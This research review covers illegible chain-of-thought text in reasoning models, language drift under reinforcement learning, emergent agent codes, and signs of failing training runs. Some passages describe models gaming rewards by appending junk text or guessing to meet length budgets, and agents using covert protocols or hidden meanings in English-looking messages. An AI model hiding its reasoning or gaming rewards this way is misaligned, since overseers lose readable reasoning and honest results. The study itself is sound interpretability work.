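Text that makes no sense in any language is harder to explain as a useful habit. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) looked for such text in 14 models. Ten were reasoning models, including R1, R1-Zero, QwQ and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The models answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond without the usual multiple-choice options. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated passages from each chain of thought, giving higher scores to less legible text.

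Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible passages and then returned to legible prose for the answer. In a chemistry problem, R1 moved from clear English to phrases such as "sending guilty ethan Benzyne A bridges". The text tended to become less legible as the reasoning went on, and harder questions produced more illegible text even after adjustment for length. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without RLVR, almost never wrote this way, so Jose considered reinforcement learning the likely cause.

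Much of the R1 result depended on which company was running the model. R1's weights are public, so many companies host it, and Jose's requests had gone to the provider Targon. Another researcher reran the code through a different provider, Novita, again with 100 questions and three responses to each.

| Measure | R1 through Targon | R1 through Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
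| Responses scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Through Novita, the complete gibberish disappeared and the answers improved. In the original data, 42 of the 60 most illegible responses (70%) had led to wrong answers. Difficult questions could explain some of this, since they produce both more errors and longer chains. But on the questions that averaged 7 or more for illegibility through Targon, which were harder than average, 78% of the answers from Targon's copy were wrong, compared with 48% from Novita's.

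The most likely explanation is that something in Targon's set-up damaged the model's output. Both providers appeared to use the same 8-bit number format, so the format alone was probably not the cause. DeepSeek no longer offered R1 through its own service, so there was no official version to compare against.

Jose found the rerun convincing and conceded that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He also agreed that the grader had scored some text as too illegible when it was merely hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports similar trouble reproducing the behaviour in open models and relying on language models as judges. Different graders gave inconsistent scores and may have marked down Chinese words that made sense in context.

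Jose still defends the results that suggest models make some use of illegible text. In one of them, QwQ gave 36% more wrong answers when its chain of thought was cut off where it became illegible and it had to answer immediately. Jose also thinks, though not confidently, that the Qwen results depend less on the provider.

Whatever the provider, this test can't isolate the effect of a nonsense word, because cutting the chain of thought there also removes the reasoning that follows. Suppose a chain adds 17, 25 and 38, and a nonsense word appears just after the first sum, 42. Cutting there also removes the second sum, 80, so accuracy would fall even if the word had no function. Jose repeated the test with passages of 500 characters instead of 5,000 and got similar results, but a more precise cut still discards everything after it.

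Jose also sampled 100 responses from QwQ to each question and found an average correlation of only 0.061 between legibility and accuracy. Illegible reasoning was therefore about as successful as legible reasoning on the same question, which is evidence against the idea that the model reasons better in a private language. He points out that illegible reasoning could still help the model more than no further reasoning.

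The rerun covered only R1, so it does not explain every report of illegible reasoning. Researchers have also seen such text in OpenAI's models, which do not depend on outside companies hosting public weights. Sullivan and Koller reproduce part of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by the research organisation METR, including the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". They also cite Jose's findings, including the QwQ test, without mentioning the rerun.

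### Attempts to produce unreadable reasoning

A team in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentored research programme on AI safety, tried to produce unreadable reasoning in controlled runs. They used GRPO on mathematics problems to train two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that had already been trained on R1's output.

The most effective way to produce odd tokens was to raise the sampling temperature to 1.5 and add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading out its next-token probabilities. In several runs on GSM8K, accuracy rose or stayed stable while more and more odd tokens appeared. With a temperature of 1.3, or without the bonus, few or no odd tokens appeared.

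A small difference in temperature can matter this much because there are so many unlikely tokens. Software applies a temperature $T$ by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results. Suppose a suitable token has a probability of 0.99, and 10,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 0.01 equally. At a temperature of 1, the chance of picking an unsuitable token is 1%. At 1.3 it is about 20%, and at 1.5 about 50%. Training can compensate by sharpening the model's probabilities, but the entropy bonus counteracts this.

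The odd tokens included "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", which recurred in runs with different random seeds. They usually appeared between sound, readable steps, and the model seemed to have learned to ignore them. In a longer run on about 64,000 more varied problems, nonsense appeared without an entropy bonus and persisted when the researchers lowered the temperature to 1 for testing. Most of the nonsense replaced filler words. The researchers could not explain why the bonus was needed on GSM8K but not in the longer run.

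They next reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so that the model earned reward for moving away from the reference model. Models often solved the problem in clear language and then added a long stretch of junk text, in one case hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. Because the junk came after the finished answer, it earned the extra reward without spoiling the reasoning. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, models with the same kind of incentive often wrote readable text throughout, probably because they rarely sampled any junk for training to reinforce.

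Length budgets were meant to encourage a compressed private shorthand. The reward was

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-0.002\,\lvert n_{\mathrm{target}}-n\rvert$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the length of the response in tokens and $n_{\mathrm{target}}$ is the budget. After 8,000 examples with a mixture of 10-token and 500-token budgets, responses to the 10-token problems averaged about 270 tokens. They were right 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the 500-token problems. The model had become more concise without inventing a code.

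A stricter run used a budget of 50 tokens for about 30,000 examples. The model learned to write exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful calculation. Under this reward, a 400-token solution that is right 90% of the time loses 0.7 for length and scores 0.2 on average, so a 50-token guess scores higher if it is right more than 20% of the time. Another version allowed some leeway around the budget and tightened it gradually. Responses fell to about 180 tokens and remained mostly legible, but accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%.

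Making a model write too much may make gibberish more likely. A developer who trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events found that its reasoning kept getting shorter, and added a penalty to keep it near a target length. A target of 1,000 tokens produced strange language, and about 1,600 produced complete nonsense. A looser target of around 600 tokens produced normal text. The model may have been padding its reasoning after it ran out of useful things to say. This evidence is anecdotal, because the developer had deleted the logs.

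None of the SPAR runs produced gibberish that appeared to help with the answer. The readable steps were enough to explain the correct answers, and when the researchers asked models what the gibberish meant, the explanations did not match the text. These mismatched explanations are weak evidence, since a model may be unable to describe a habit that affects its output. The researchers proposed a more direct test but did not run it. They would train one copy of the original model on the unedited responses and another on the same responses with the gibberish deleted, then compare the two models' accuracy.

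### Drift as a distance from human language

The SPAR runs added unusual pressures, two of which rewarded odd text directly. Sullivan and Koller ask whether ordinary RLVR is enough. They define a model's language drift as its average KL divergence from human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\mathrm{HL}}(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\bigr)\right]$$

$P_{\mathrm{HL}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, which nobody can calculate in practice. Drift is large when the model gives low probability to things people often write, because the human distribution comes first in the measure. The measure covers the reasoning and the answer together.

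The first of the paper's three theorems is that RLVR places no limit on drift. The proof constructs a policy that nearly always writes the chain of thought a person would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. This policy can answer correctly after any text, but a real model that depends on its reasoning often could not, so for hard problems the reward restricts drift more than the theorem suggests.

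Sullivan and Koller confirmed that their own models' answers depended on the chain of thought. When they replaced it with one of similar length from another question, the probability of the original answer fell by around 0.6 in Llama models after RLVR and around 0.9 in Qwen models.

The second theorem places a finite limit on drift under supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary likelihood training on example responses. The limit exists because the model must keep giving reasonable probability to a fixed body of text. It may be large, so a particular fine-tuned model could still drift further than a particular RLVR model.

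According to the third, any limit on drift can be loosened to permit a higher expected reward. The best possible policy always gives the answer most likely to be correct. Its drift is infinite because it gives zero probability to other answers that people sometimes give. Sullivan and Koller conclude that constraining language drift always limits performance, and suggest that reasoning therefore cannot be kept easy to follow without losing some performance.

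That suggestion does not follow from the theorem. Suppose people answering a question always write a clear derivation, but copy down the wrong number 10% of the time. A model writes the same derivations in the same proportions and copies the number correctly with probability $q$. Its drift is then

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{q}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{1-q}$$

| Model's chance of a correct answer | Drift |
|---|---|
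| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |

The drift grows without limit as the model's mistakes disappear, even though its reasoning stays as readable as a person's. A cap on drift would limit the reward here by forcing the model to make some human mistakes.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts as language drift. They reason that on a problem people usually get wrong, a model that kept human-like reasoning would have to give correct answers after incorrect steps, so the steps would no longer mean what they used to. But the model could instead write a clear, correct derivation that few people would have found. The measure counts this as drift because the derivation is rare in human writing, even though a reader could follow every line.

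The theorem also does not specify how much drift a useful gain in reward requires, and Sullivan and Koller report no experiment to test it. Researchers have to measure how much performance a model loses when its reasoning is kept readable. DeepSeek's comparison found a small loss, though this is limited evidence.

Their experiments instead compare RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each method. To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought at ten points and had three other models guess the final answer from the text so far, without seeing the question. A guess counted as a match if it agreed with the trained model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. In a second test, models trained with the same method but different seeds made the guesses.

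| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to other models, RLVR minus fine-tuning | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility between seeds, RLVR minus fine-tuning | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

The accuracies before training count an answer as right even if the model then invented another question. For Qwen, much of the task was learning to stop after the answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn more about solving the problems, and RLVR left their reasoning harder to follow than fine-tuning did. The results were similar when Sullivan and Koller chose checkpoints with matching accuracy. They think this supports their hypothesis that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour rather than make more use of what it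 can already do.

The pattern is consistent with an effect of novelty, but three models from different families are too few to isolate it. The comparison also measures the gap between RLVR and fine-tuning, not the change from before RLVR. Fine-tuning used human-written GSM8K solutions, and if the readers had already learned that style, they would have found the fine-tuned models' solutions easier to follow regardless of RLVR's effect.

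The drift was mild. After RLVR, a Llama model worked out "2 fewer than 25" by writing "2 - 25 = 23". The expression is backwards, but the answer is right and a reader can follow the step. Sullivan and Koller say that none of their models' reasoning became as illegible as some of the reasoning from frontier models.

### Shorthand, residue or damage

If unreadable reasoning is a useful private shorthand, the odd words carry information that the model needs. A weak form of this claim has some support. The switch to "undefined" saves a token, and Sullivan and Koller cite work in which prompting alone got models to compress text into a form that models could read but people could not. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how well weaker models could finish a task from part of a stronger model's reasoning. Across 85,000 chains of thought from 12 models, the chains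 from the highest-performing and most efficient models helped the weaker models least. However, a chain can be unhelpful because it skips steps, even if every sentence is in plain English.

There is less evidence for a shorthand that works better than ordinary language. Illegible responses from QwQ were no more accurate than legible ones, and under the SPAR length budgets, models shortened their reasoning or guessed instead of developing a code. The Claude models in Jose's test also performed well with legible reasoning, though Jose notes that they may have had less RLVR than other leading models.

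The odd words may instead be useless but harmless, and training may have reinforced them only because they happened to occur in successful responses. This explanation fits the SPAR runs best, where the nonsense sat between readable steps that were sufficient on their own. Jose favours a related explanation in which the words have no useful meaning but still help, for example because each extra token gives the network another round of computation. Replacing the nonsense with different text of the same length would test this. Sullivan and Koller made a similar swap and found that the words mattered, but the reasoning they tested was readable to begin with.

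Damage during training or afterwards should make both the text and the answers worse, and repairing it should improve both. R1's results through Targon and Novita closely match this prediction. DeepSeek also reports that temperatures above 0.7 produced incoherent text in the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning, so it lowered the temperature. Numerical errors can cause similar harm during training, as they did in LongCat-Next.

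Reading the text is a poor way to choose between these accounts. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) defined a step's importance as the change in expected reward from including it, estimated by sampling many continuations. They then trained a model to predict this importance from the text. Its predictions improved considerably on incorrect responses but remained far from the best possible score on correct ones. If the importance of a readable step is hard to judge from the text, a reader's impression that a strange word does nothing is also weak evidence.

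More than one explanation may apply to the same model. Nonsense that starts as a useless by-product of training becomes part of the context for later tokens, and the model could learn to use it if training runs long enough. Experiments on different models, or at different stages of training, could then give conflicting results.

The strongest test would again be to delete only the nonsense words and train a model on what remains. A critic of Jose's paper predicted, with 90% confidence, that this would reduce performance by no more than 3% for any of the models in the study. Jose expected a larger loss for models whose reasoning was as illegible as OpenAI o3's, because useful words are hard to separate from useless ones. He had planned a version of this experiment but never ran it.

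## Telling gibberish from a language that agents have invented

Strange words are easier to test for meaning in a conversation than in a chain of thought, because another agent has to act on them. Researchers have used this in experiments on emergent communication, in which agents trained on a shared task develop a signalling system because it helps them do the task. The agents usually start with no language, so any meaning their symbols acquire must come from the training.

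### How a code forms from nothing

The simplest experiment is a referential game. A sender sees which of two objects is the target and sends a symbol that has no meaning yet. A receiver sees the symbol and picks an object. Both agents earn a reward if the receiver picks the target.

Suppose the objects are a hat and a ball, and the symbols are 1 and 2. At first both agents act at random and succeed half the time. By chance, a few early updates leave the receiver 52% likely to pick the hat when it receives 1, and 52% likely to pick the ball when it receives 2. When the target is the hat, sending 1 now succeeds 52% of the time and sending 2 succeeds 48%, so policy-gradient updates make the sender favour 1. As each agent becomes more consistent, the other does too, and their success rate rises towards 100%. If the early updates had favoured the opposite pairing, 1 would have come to mean the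 ball.

With more objects and longer messages, many codes work equally well, and few of them look like a human language. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a game called Task & Talk.

The game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dashed or solid. A-BOT sees one object. Q-BOT can't see it but must name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, and A-BOT doesn't know which two. Q-BOT sends a symbol and A-BOT replies with one. After a second exchange, Q-BOT guesses the two attributes. Both agents receive 1 point if the whole guess is right and −10 otherwise. Kottur and colleagues trained them with REINFORCE on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

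| Symbols for Q-BOT | Symbols for A-BOT | A-BOT's memory | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | Erased between rounds | 100% | 74.4% |

When each bot had 64 symbols, A-BOT mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies together as a code for the object. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a filled red triangle. Q-BOT had in effect memorised a list of codes and their objects, which did not include new objects.

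Kottur and colleagues then allowed Q-BOT three symbols, enough for one per attribute, and A-BOT twelve, enough for one per colour, shape and style. Q-BOT instead conveyed the whole task with its first symbol, and A-BOT divided the 16 possible answers among pairs of replies, so its second reply meant nothing without its first.

A readable code appeared only when A-BOT had four symbols and no memory of the previous round. Q-BOT asked about colour with X, shape with Y and style with Z. A-BOT's reply of 1 meant blue after X and triangle after Y.

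Q-BOT asked a fixed pair of questions for each task, so a perfect code could hardly have turned out otherwise. Two replies with four symbols each allow 16 combinations, exactly the number of possible answers, so the replies cannot also depend on the attribute the task leaves out. Q-BOT asked X in both the colour-and-shape task and the colour-and-style task, so the reply to X could not depend on style in the first task or on shape in the second. Without a memory, A-BOT could not tell the two tasks apart, so its reply had to depend on colour alone. With a memory, it could still have made the meaning of its second reply depend on the first.

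The test on new objects was small. The percentages match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, or 13 objects with six tasks each. But the agents earned full reward on the training objects under all three conditions, so the reward did not favour the readable code during training.

### Codes with and without human concepts

A richer setting can produce something closer to words. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, trained agents that moved around a simulated plane with coloured landmarks. An agent's private goal might require another agent to go to a particular landmark, and the agents could communicate only with 20 symbols. The average reward in new trials was −0.39 with the symbols and −0.92 without them.

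The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmark colours and, in larger groups, each other. In the two-agent setting, they typically sent the symbol for "go to" first, because the receiver could start moving towards the middle of the landmarks before it learned which one to visit. When the world had only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it.

This code came from training on the task reward plus two rewards that Mordatch and Abbeel added, one for predicting other agents' goals and one for reusing symbols that were already common. They had also tried allowing fewer symbols, but training got stuck at a poor local optimum where different concepts became confused. With 20 symbols available and a reward for reuse, the agents could try many symbols early on and settle on fewer later.

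A code can work well without matching human concepts. In *How agents see things* (2018), Facebook researchers Bouchacourt and Baroni reran a referential game with photographs from 463 categories, such as beavers and bayonets. In one version, both agents saw the same two photographs. In another, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two categories, which should have encouraged the agents to communicate about the category.

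Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the image data with random numbers. Agents from the same-photograph game still succeeded 95% of the time and those from the other game 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. For more than 99% of these random pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the target changed. The symbols therefore seem to have expressed a comparison between the two inputs, a little like "the brighter one", rather than a category.

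The agents' internal representations had also moved away from what the pictures showed. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the original image data to −0.27 in the sender's representation, while the similarity between a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. The receiver's representations had changed in much the same way, so the two agents could still agree. Facebook's *Toward a deeper understanding of the way AI agents see things* explains that they could do so without recognising that a Boston terrier and a Chihuahua are both dogs.

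### When a message communicates

A message communicates if it varies with something the sender knows and changes what the receiver does. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) call the first condition positive signalling and the second positive listening. Their definition of positive signalling also covers messages that vary with the sender's own actions.

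Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For messages $m$ and quantities wanted $w$, it is

$$I(M;W)=\sum_{m,w}p(m,w)\log\frac{p(m,w)}{p(m)\,p(w)}$$

Suppose a speaker wants one, two or three hats, each equally often, and repeats the word "hat" some number of times. A listener then hands over some hats, and both earn a reward if the number is right. The mutual information between the message and the number wanted is zero when the message reveals nothing about that number.

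| | Working code | Ignored code | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats when the speaker wants 1, 2 or 3 hats | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Hats handed over | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Success | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Mutual information between hats wanted and repeats | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Success after shuffling messages between games | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The speaker sends the same messages in the working code and the ignored code, so only the listener's behaviour can tell the two codes apart. The loop and the ignored code earn the same reward, even though the ignored messages carry full information about what the speaker wants.

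A message can also affect the listener without carrying information about what the speaker wants. Suppose the speaker picks the number of repeats at random, and both agents take an odd number to mean that the speaker gets the hats and an even number to mean that the listener does. The message then prevents conflicting claims, as a coin toss would. Shuffling the messages would lower the reward, even though the number of repeats is unrelated to how many hats the speaker wanted.

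Lowe and colleagues found that training can produce informative messages that no agent uses. In their experiments, two agents played simple games in which each agent had a table setting its reward for every combination of actions. The tables changed every round, and both agents could see them. Before acting, each agent sent one symbol.

The symbols carried information about the sender's next action. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random one before delivery, so that the real messages could not affect anything. The mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action hardly changed.

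| Training | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random messages delivered instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The agents also earned nearly the same rewards with real and random messages, at 1.43 and 1.42 in the two-action games. The messages carried information because one network produced both the action and the message. To choose well, the network had to group situations by their best action, and the message output used the same representation. Even an untrained message output therefore produced different symbols for different actions. Most of this effect disappeared when a separate network produced the messages.

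The agents had little reason to use the messages, because they could predict each other's actions about as well from the reward tables alone. Lowe and colleagues expect this failure could occur whenever actions and messages share network layers, but they do not claim that it is common.

### Testing the messages

No single measurement can establish both conditions, so researchers need several tests on a large sample of games.

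1. Give the receiver messages from other games and measure how much reward the agents lose. Blank messages are a poorer substitute, because a network can fail on unfamiliar input even if it never used the content of the messages. Lowe and colleagues recommend comparing the agents with others trained from scratch without a channel.
2. Estimate the mutual information between the messages and what only the sender knows, then repeat the estimate after pairing each message with the wrong game. Small samples can be very misleading. In three games with three different messages and three different quantities, the estimate is 1.10 even if the speaker chose the messages at random.
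3. Change a message while keeping everything else in the game the same, and record how the receiver's behaviour changes. Lowe and colleagues call the result the causal influence of communication. In their two-action games, changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of cases.
4. Pair agents from separate training runs. If they fail together but succeed with their original partners, their success depended on conventions specific to each pair.
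5. Test the agents on combinations missing from training, such as a red dotted square when they have seen only other red, dotted and square objects.

To see whether a message affects the listener, researchers have to compare the listener's behaviour within the same situation. Suppose that "I will take the hats" makes the listener ask for the balls when the balls are valuable and for the book when they aren't. An average over all games could show no link between the message and the listener's choice, even though the listener used the message every time.

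Pairing agents with different partners can show how widely a code works. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents to collect items on a grid. Each agent saw the value of only one of two items, and both had to pick up the more valuable one at the same moment. The pairs succeeded more than 95% of the time, but an agent paired with a copy of itself failed because it had learned to interpret its partner's messages but not its own. Agents trained with several partners, and sometimes with copies of themselves, developed a code that they could both send and understand.

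Agents can communicate and still fail a test on new combinations. The codebook in Kottur and colleagues' study conveyed the training objects perfectly but failed on most new ones. Agents may also do well with a partner they didn't train with, even if both ignore messages, because they follow the same fixed habit. Shuffling the messages would identify this case, because their reward would not fall.

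### A negotiation with one informative speaker

The experiment closest to Facebook's used the same kind of game but no English. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divided peppers, cherries and strawberries, each with its own private values for them. On each turn, an agent sent a short string of arbitrary symbols and made a proposal. In the version that tested these symbols, neither agent saw the other's proposals, but either could accept the latest one unseen.

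When each agent was rewarded only for its own points, most messages repeated a single symbol whatever the items were. Together, the agents earned 75% of the best possible total, compared with 77% without communication. When each was rewarded for their combined points, they earned 99% with the symbols and 95% without them.

Cao and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict each agent's values from the items and the messages. With neither, it was right 20% of the time.

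| Reward | Agent A's values | Agent B's values |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 21% | 25% |
| Sum of both agents' points | 26% | 81% |

A single conversation can include both a working code and empty repetition. When the agents shared a reward, they took on different roles. In one negotiation, A sent a string of six 3s on both of its turns, and B sent "6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4". A person would probably find both equally meaningless, but across many games A's messages revealed almost nothing, while B's revealed its values, which A used to choose a proposal.

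A classifier's accuracy can also give the false impression that agents are communicating. For the agents rewarded only for their own points, the classifier predicted the accepted deal 94% of the time. It did just as well without the messages, because these agents always asked for everything and the list of items was enough to predict the deal.

A single message can also mix language and gibberish. The opening words might convey an offer while the rest is a meaningless loop, or the repetition might protect the offer against misreading. A researcher could test this by replacing only the repeated part and checking whether the receiver's behaviour changes.

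### Whether Alice and Bob had a language

Commentators disagreed about whether Facebook's Alice and Bob transcript showed a language. Mike Lewis told Snopes that "in some sense, they had a simple language" that was hard for people to understand. The Register wrote that the bots were "hardly speaking in a language, let alone developing one".

They disagreed partly over what the word "language" means. The Register also quoted Ryan Lowe, who later led the study of random messages. He said that the codes agents invent are "very simple and never language-like", and that a language has syntax and grammar. By that standard the codebook in Task & Talk is not a language, but it could be one in Lewis's looser sense, because the agents used it to communicate.

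On Language Log, Mark Liberman separated the two senses of "language". He said people could reasonably use the word for the bots' system, since they already use it for the ones and zeros of machine code. He thought the system was probably not like a human language, but that there was too little information to tell. Whatever the system is called, the factual question is whether its messages conveyed anything. Lewis's statement carries some weight because he had access to the runs, but the negotiation paper does not report any test of it.

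The transcript offers little support for the simplest translation, which is to count Bob's repeated words, as in Batra's example of saying "the" five times to ask for five items. Bob's six messages contain "i" 3, 1, 5, 1, 5 and 3 times, which would be an odd series of requests in a negotiation. Alice's replies do not follow the count either. Alice answers "a ball" and "zero" after the messages with one "i", and "a ball" and "0" after those with five.

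Alice says "to me" eight times whenever its message begins "balls have zero" or "balls have 0", and seven times whenever it begins "balls have a ball", so the number of repeats adds no information beyond the opening words. These patterns are evidence against a code based on the number of repeats, but six messages from each bot are too few to rule out a more complicated code. Alice's replies could depend on the whole conversation or on its private values.

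The excerpt is not enough to answer the question, because it leaves out the items, both bots' values and the final division. Even with those details, showing that a bot's messages vary with its values would require many negotiations, because the values stay the same throughout each one. Finding out whether Alice used Bob's messages would also require changing those messages and running Alice's network again.

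Cao and colleagues' results make it seem less likely that Facebook's bots had invented a working code, since Facebook's reinforcement learning also rewarded each agent for its own points. But unlike Cao and colleagues' agents, Facebook's bots started with English, so they already had shared meanings to build on or distort. They also had to work out the agreed division from the conversation, whereas Cao and colleagues' agents could complete a deal without agreeing in words.

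### What a rerun could show

Lewis and colleagues released their code and the human dialogues, so other researchers could recreate the conditions that produced the drift. These researchers would train the imitation model, make two copies, and train both on the game's reward without supervised updates. They would also need to save checkpoints and record the items, values, messages and final divisions from thousands of negotiations.

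A link between the messages and the sender's values would not by itself show that the bots were communicating. The network received its items and values again at every token, and it used the same weights for reading and writing. Its values could therefore affect its wording even if the other bot ignored the messages, much as the chosen action affected the unused messages in Lowe and colleagues' games.

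The researchers could replace Bob's messages with ones from a negotiation in which he valued the same items differently. If Alice's offers and recorded division did not change, the bots must have been relying on fixed habits. If they did change, adding or removing a single "i" would show whether the number of repeats mattered. The same test on "to me" would show whether Alice's loop had any effect.

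A fall in the agreement rate would be harder to interpret. Each bot reads the conversation to decide what to record, so replacing messages on only one side leaves the bots with different conversations. Their records could then conflict even if the original messages had served only as a shared random signal. The researchers would also have to check whether Bob's messages helped Alice offer items that Bob valued and she did not. If so, that would be good evidence that information about Bob's values had reached Alice.

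Pairing Alice from one run with Bob from another would show whether each pair had developed its own code. If the drifted bots also did well when paired with the original imitation model, some of their English must have kept its old meaning. Testing the bots on the 252 combinations of items and values that Lewis and colleagues set aside would show whether a code worked beyond the cases in which it formed.

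Rerunning the training would not recover the original bots. Lewis and colleagues do not describe the settings of the failed runs in detail, and another random seed could lead to a different code or none. Several runs could show how often this kind of training produces communication, but not what Bob's "i can i i everything else" meant.

### Codes between language-model agents

Recent studies start with agents that already know human languages. Some ask the agents to invent a code, and the agents can adapt to each other through the text in their context rather than through weight updates. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) forbids natural language and prompts a sender to build messages from a few letters, such as "A B A" for a small red circle. The sender is also told to use the same code for the same kind of object and different codes for different objects. Kottur and colleagues had hoped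 these properties would emerge from the game itself. The agents also write a short rationale for each move, so researchers can compare the meaning the agents state with how they use the code.

Pressure to keep messages short can also push agents away from English. *GlossoGen* (2026) compares groups of agents limited to 150 characters for their messages with groups limited to 2,000, with and without a postmortem stage. With the 150-character limit and the postmortem, agents developed messages that the paper describes as systematic and more than a set of abbreviations, but most of these runs failed at the task.

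*GlossoGen* measures how far the agents' messages are from English by their perplexity under GPT-2. This helps find unusual messages, but a precise code and random letters can both have high perplexity, and a loop such as Alice's can have low perplexity. Success at the task helps to tell a code from gibberish, provided the agents could not have succeeded without the messages.

Readable messages also need testing. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) cites work in which agents' messages looked like human language but secretly carried other meanings, as the caption "Mike has a hat" did in the picture game.

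Shared pretraining complicates the test with agents from separate runs. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models with similar designs and training can independently develop covert protocols that outsiders find hard to interpret. Two such models might understand each other's codes without having practised together, so this would not show that their messages were plain English. Pairing each model with a person or a very different model would test that better.

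## Diagnosing a failing run and stopping it

Developers often have to decide whether to stop a run before they know what is wrong with it. While they investigate, the run keeps using expensive hardware, and further updates may reinforce the fault. They can examine the metrics logged at each step, samples of the model's text, and saved checkpoints.

### Signatures in the log

The table shows what six logged quantities usually do in five kinds of failure. KL distance is the divergence from the reference model. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, which indicates how strongly a batch pushes on the weights. Repetition is the share of responses that loop. E marks a pattern observed in experiments, I marks an inference from how training works, and D marks something true by definition.

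| Failure | Reward | KL distance | Entropy | Gradient norm | Length | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimum | Steady, below what a plain answer earns (D) | Levels off (I) | Steady, often low (I) | Small or noisy (I) | Steady (I) | Steady (I) |
| Language drift | Rises or holds (E) | Rises (I) | No fixed direction (I) | Looks normal (I) | Can rise (E) | Can rise (E) |
| Over-optimisation | Rises while true quality falls (E) | Rises (E) | Usually falls (I) | Looks normal (I) | Often rises (E) | Rises if the scorer favours it (E) |
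| Entropy collapse | Levels off (I) | Rises, then levels off (I) | Near zero (D) | Shrinks as responses become alike (I) | Varies less (I) | High between responses, not always within them (I) |
| Numerical failure | Falls, or never rises (E) | Can look normal at first (E) | Can rise (E) | Spikes, sometimes late (E) | Can jump beforehand (E) | No fixed direction (I) |

More than half the entries are inferences, and several rows overlap. Drift and over-optimisation can look identical in all six columns, because they differ in whether the scorer scores the odd text higher than normal text or just doesn't penalise it. Logs are therefore useful for choosing which test to run next, but they aren't enough to identify the cause.

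The KL entry for numerical failure comes from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*. In the GRPO run that used recalculated probabilities, two KL estimates stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling. These estimates measured distance from the policy that generated the batch, not from the reference model. The trainer computed both of the probabilities being compared, so the estimates did not directly show disagreement between the trainer and the generation software. The gradient norm spiked only later. In the REINFORCE runs, the reward and the gradient norm went wrong at the same time.

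A KL reading can also be flat by design. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) adjusted the strength of the penalty during some runs to hold the divergence near a target:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the relative distance from the target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the divergence is far too high, $\beta$ grows by 2% per update and doubles in about 35 updates. With such a controller, the KL distance may stay steady while $\beta$ climbs if the policy is under growing pressure to leave normal language, so developers need to log both.

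Averages over all responses can hide a fault too. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes raising the output limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens in stages. Late in each stage, the last parts of responses became garbled and their perplexity rose. Loops lower perplexity, so an alarm for low perplexity alone would have missed this fault. MiniMax found that wrong responses were growing much faster than right ones. If right responses end by token 15,000 and wrong ones continue to 40,000, every update to the later positions lowers the probability of what the model wrote there, and none reinforces a good alternative. Plotting length separately for right and wrong responses would reveal the difference in growth.

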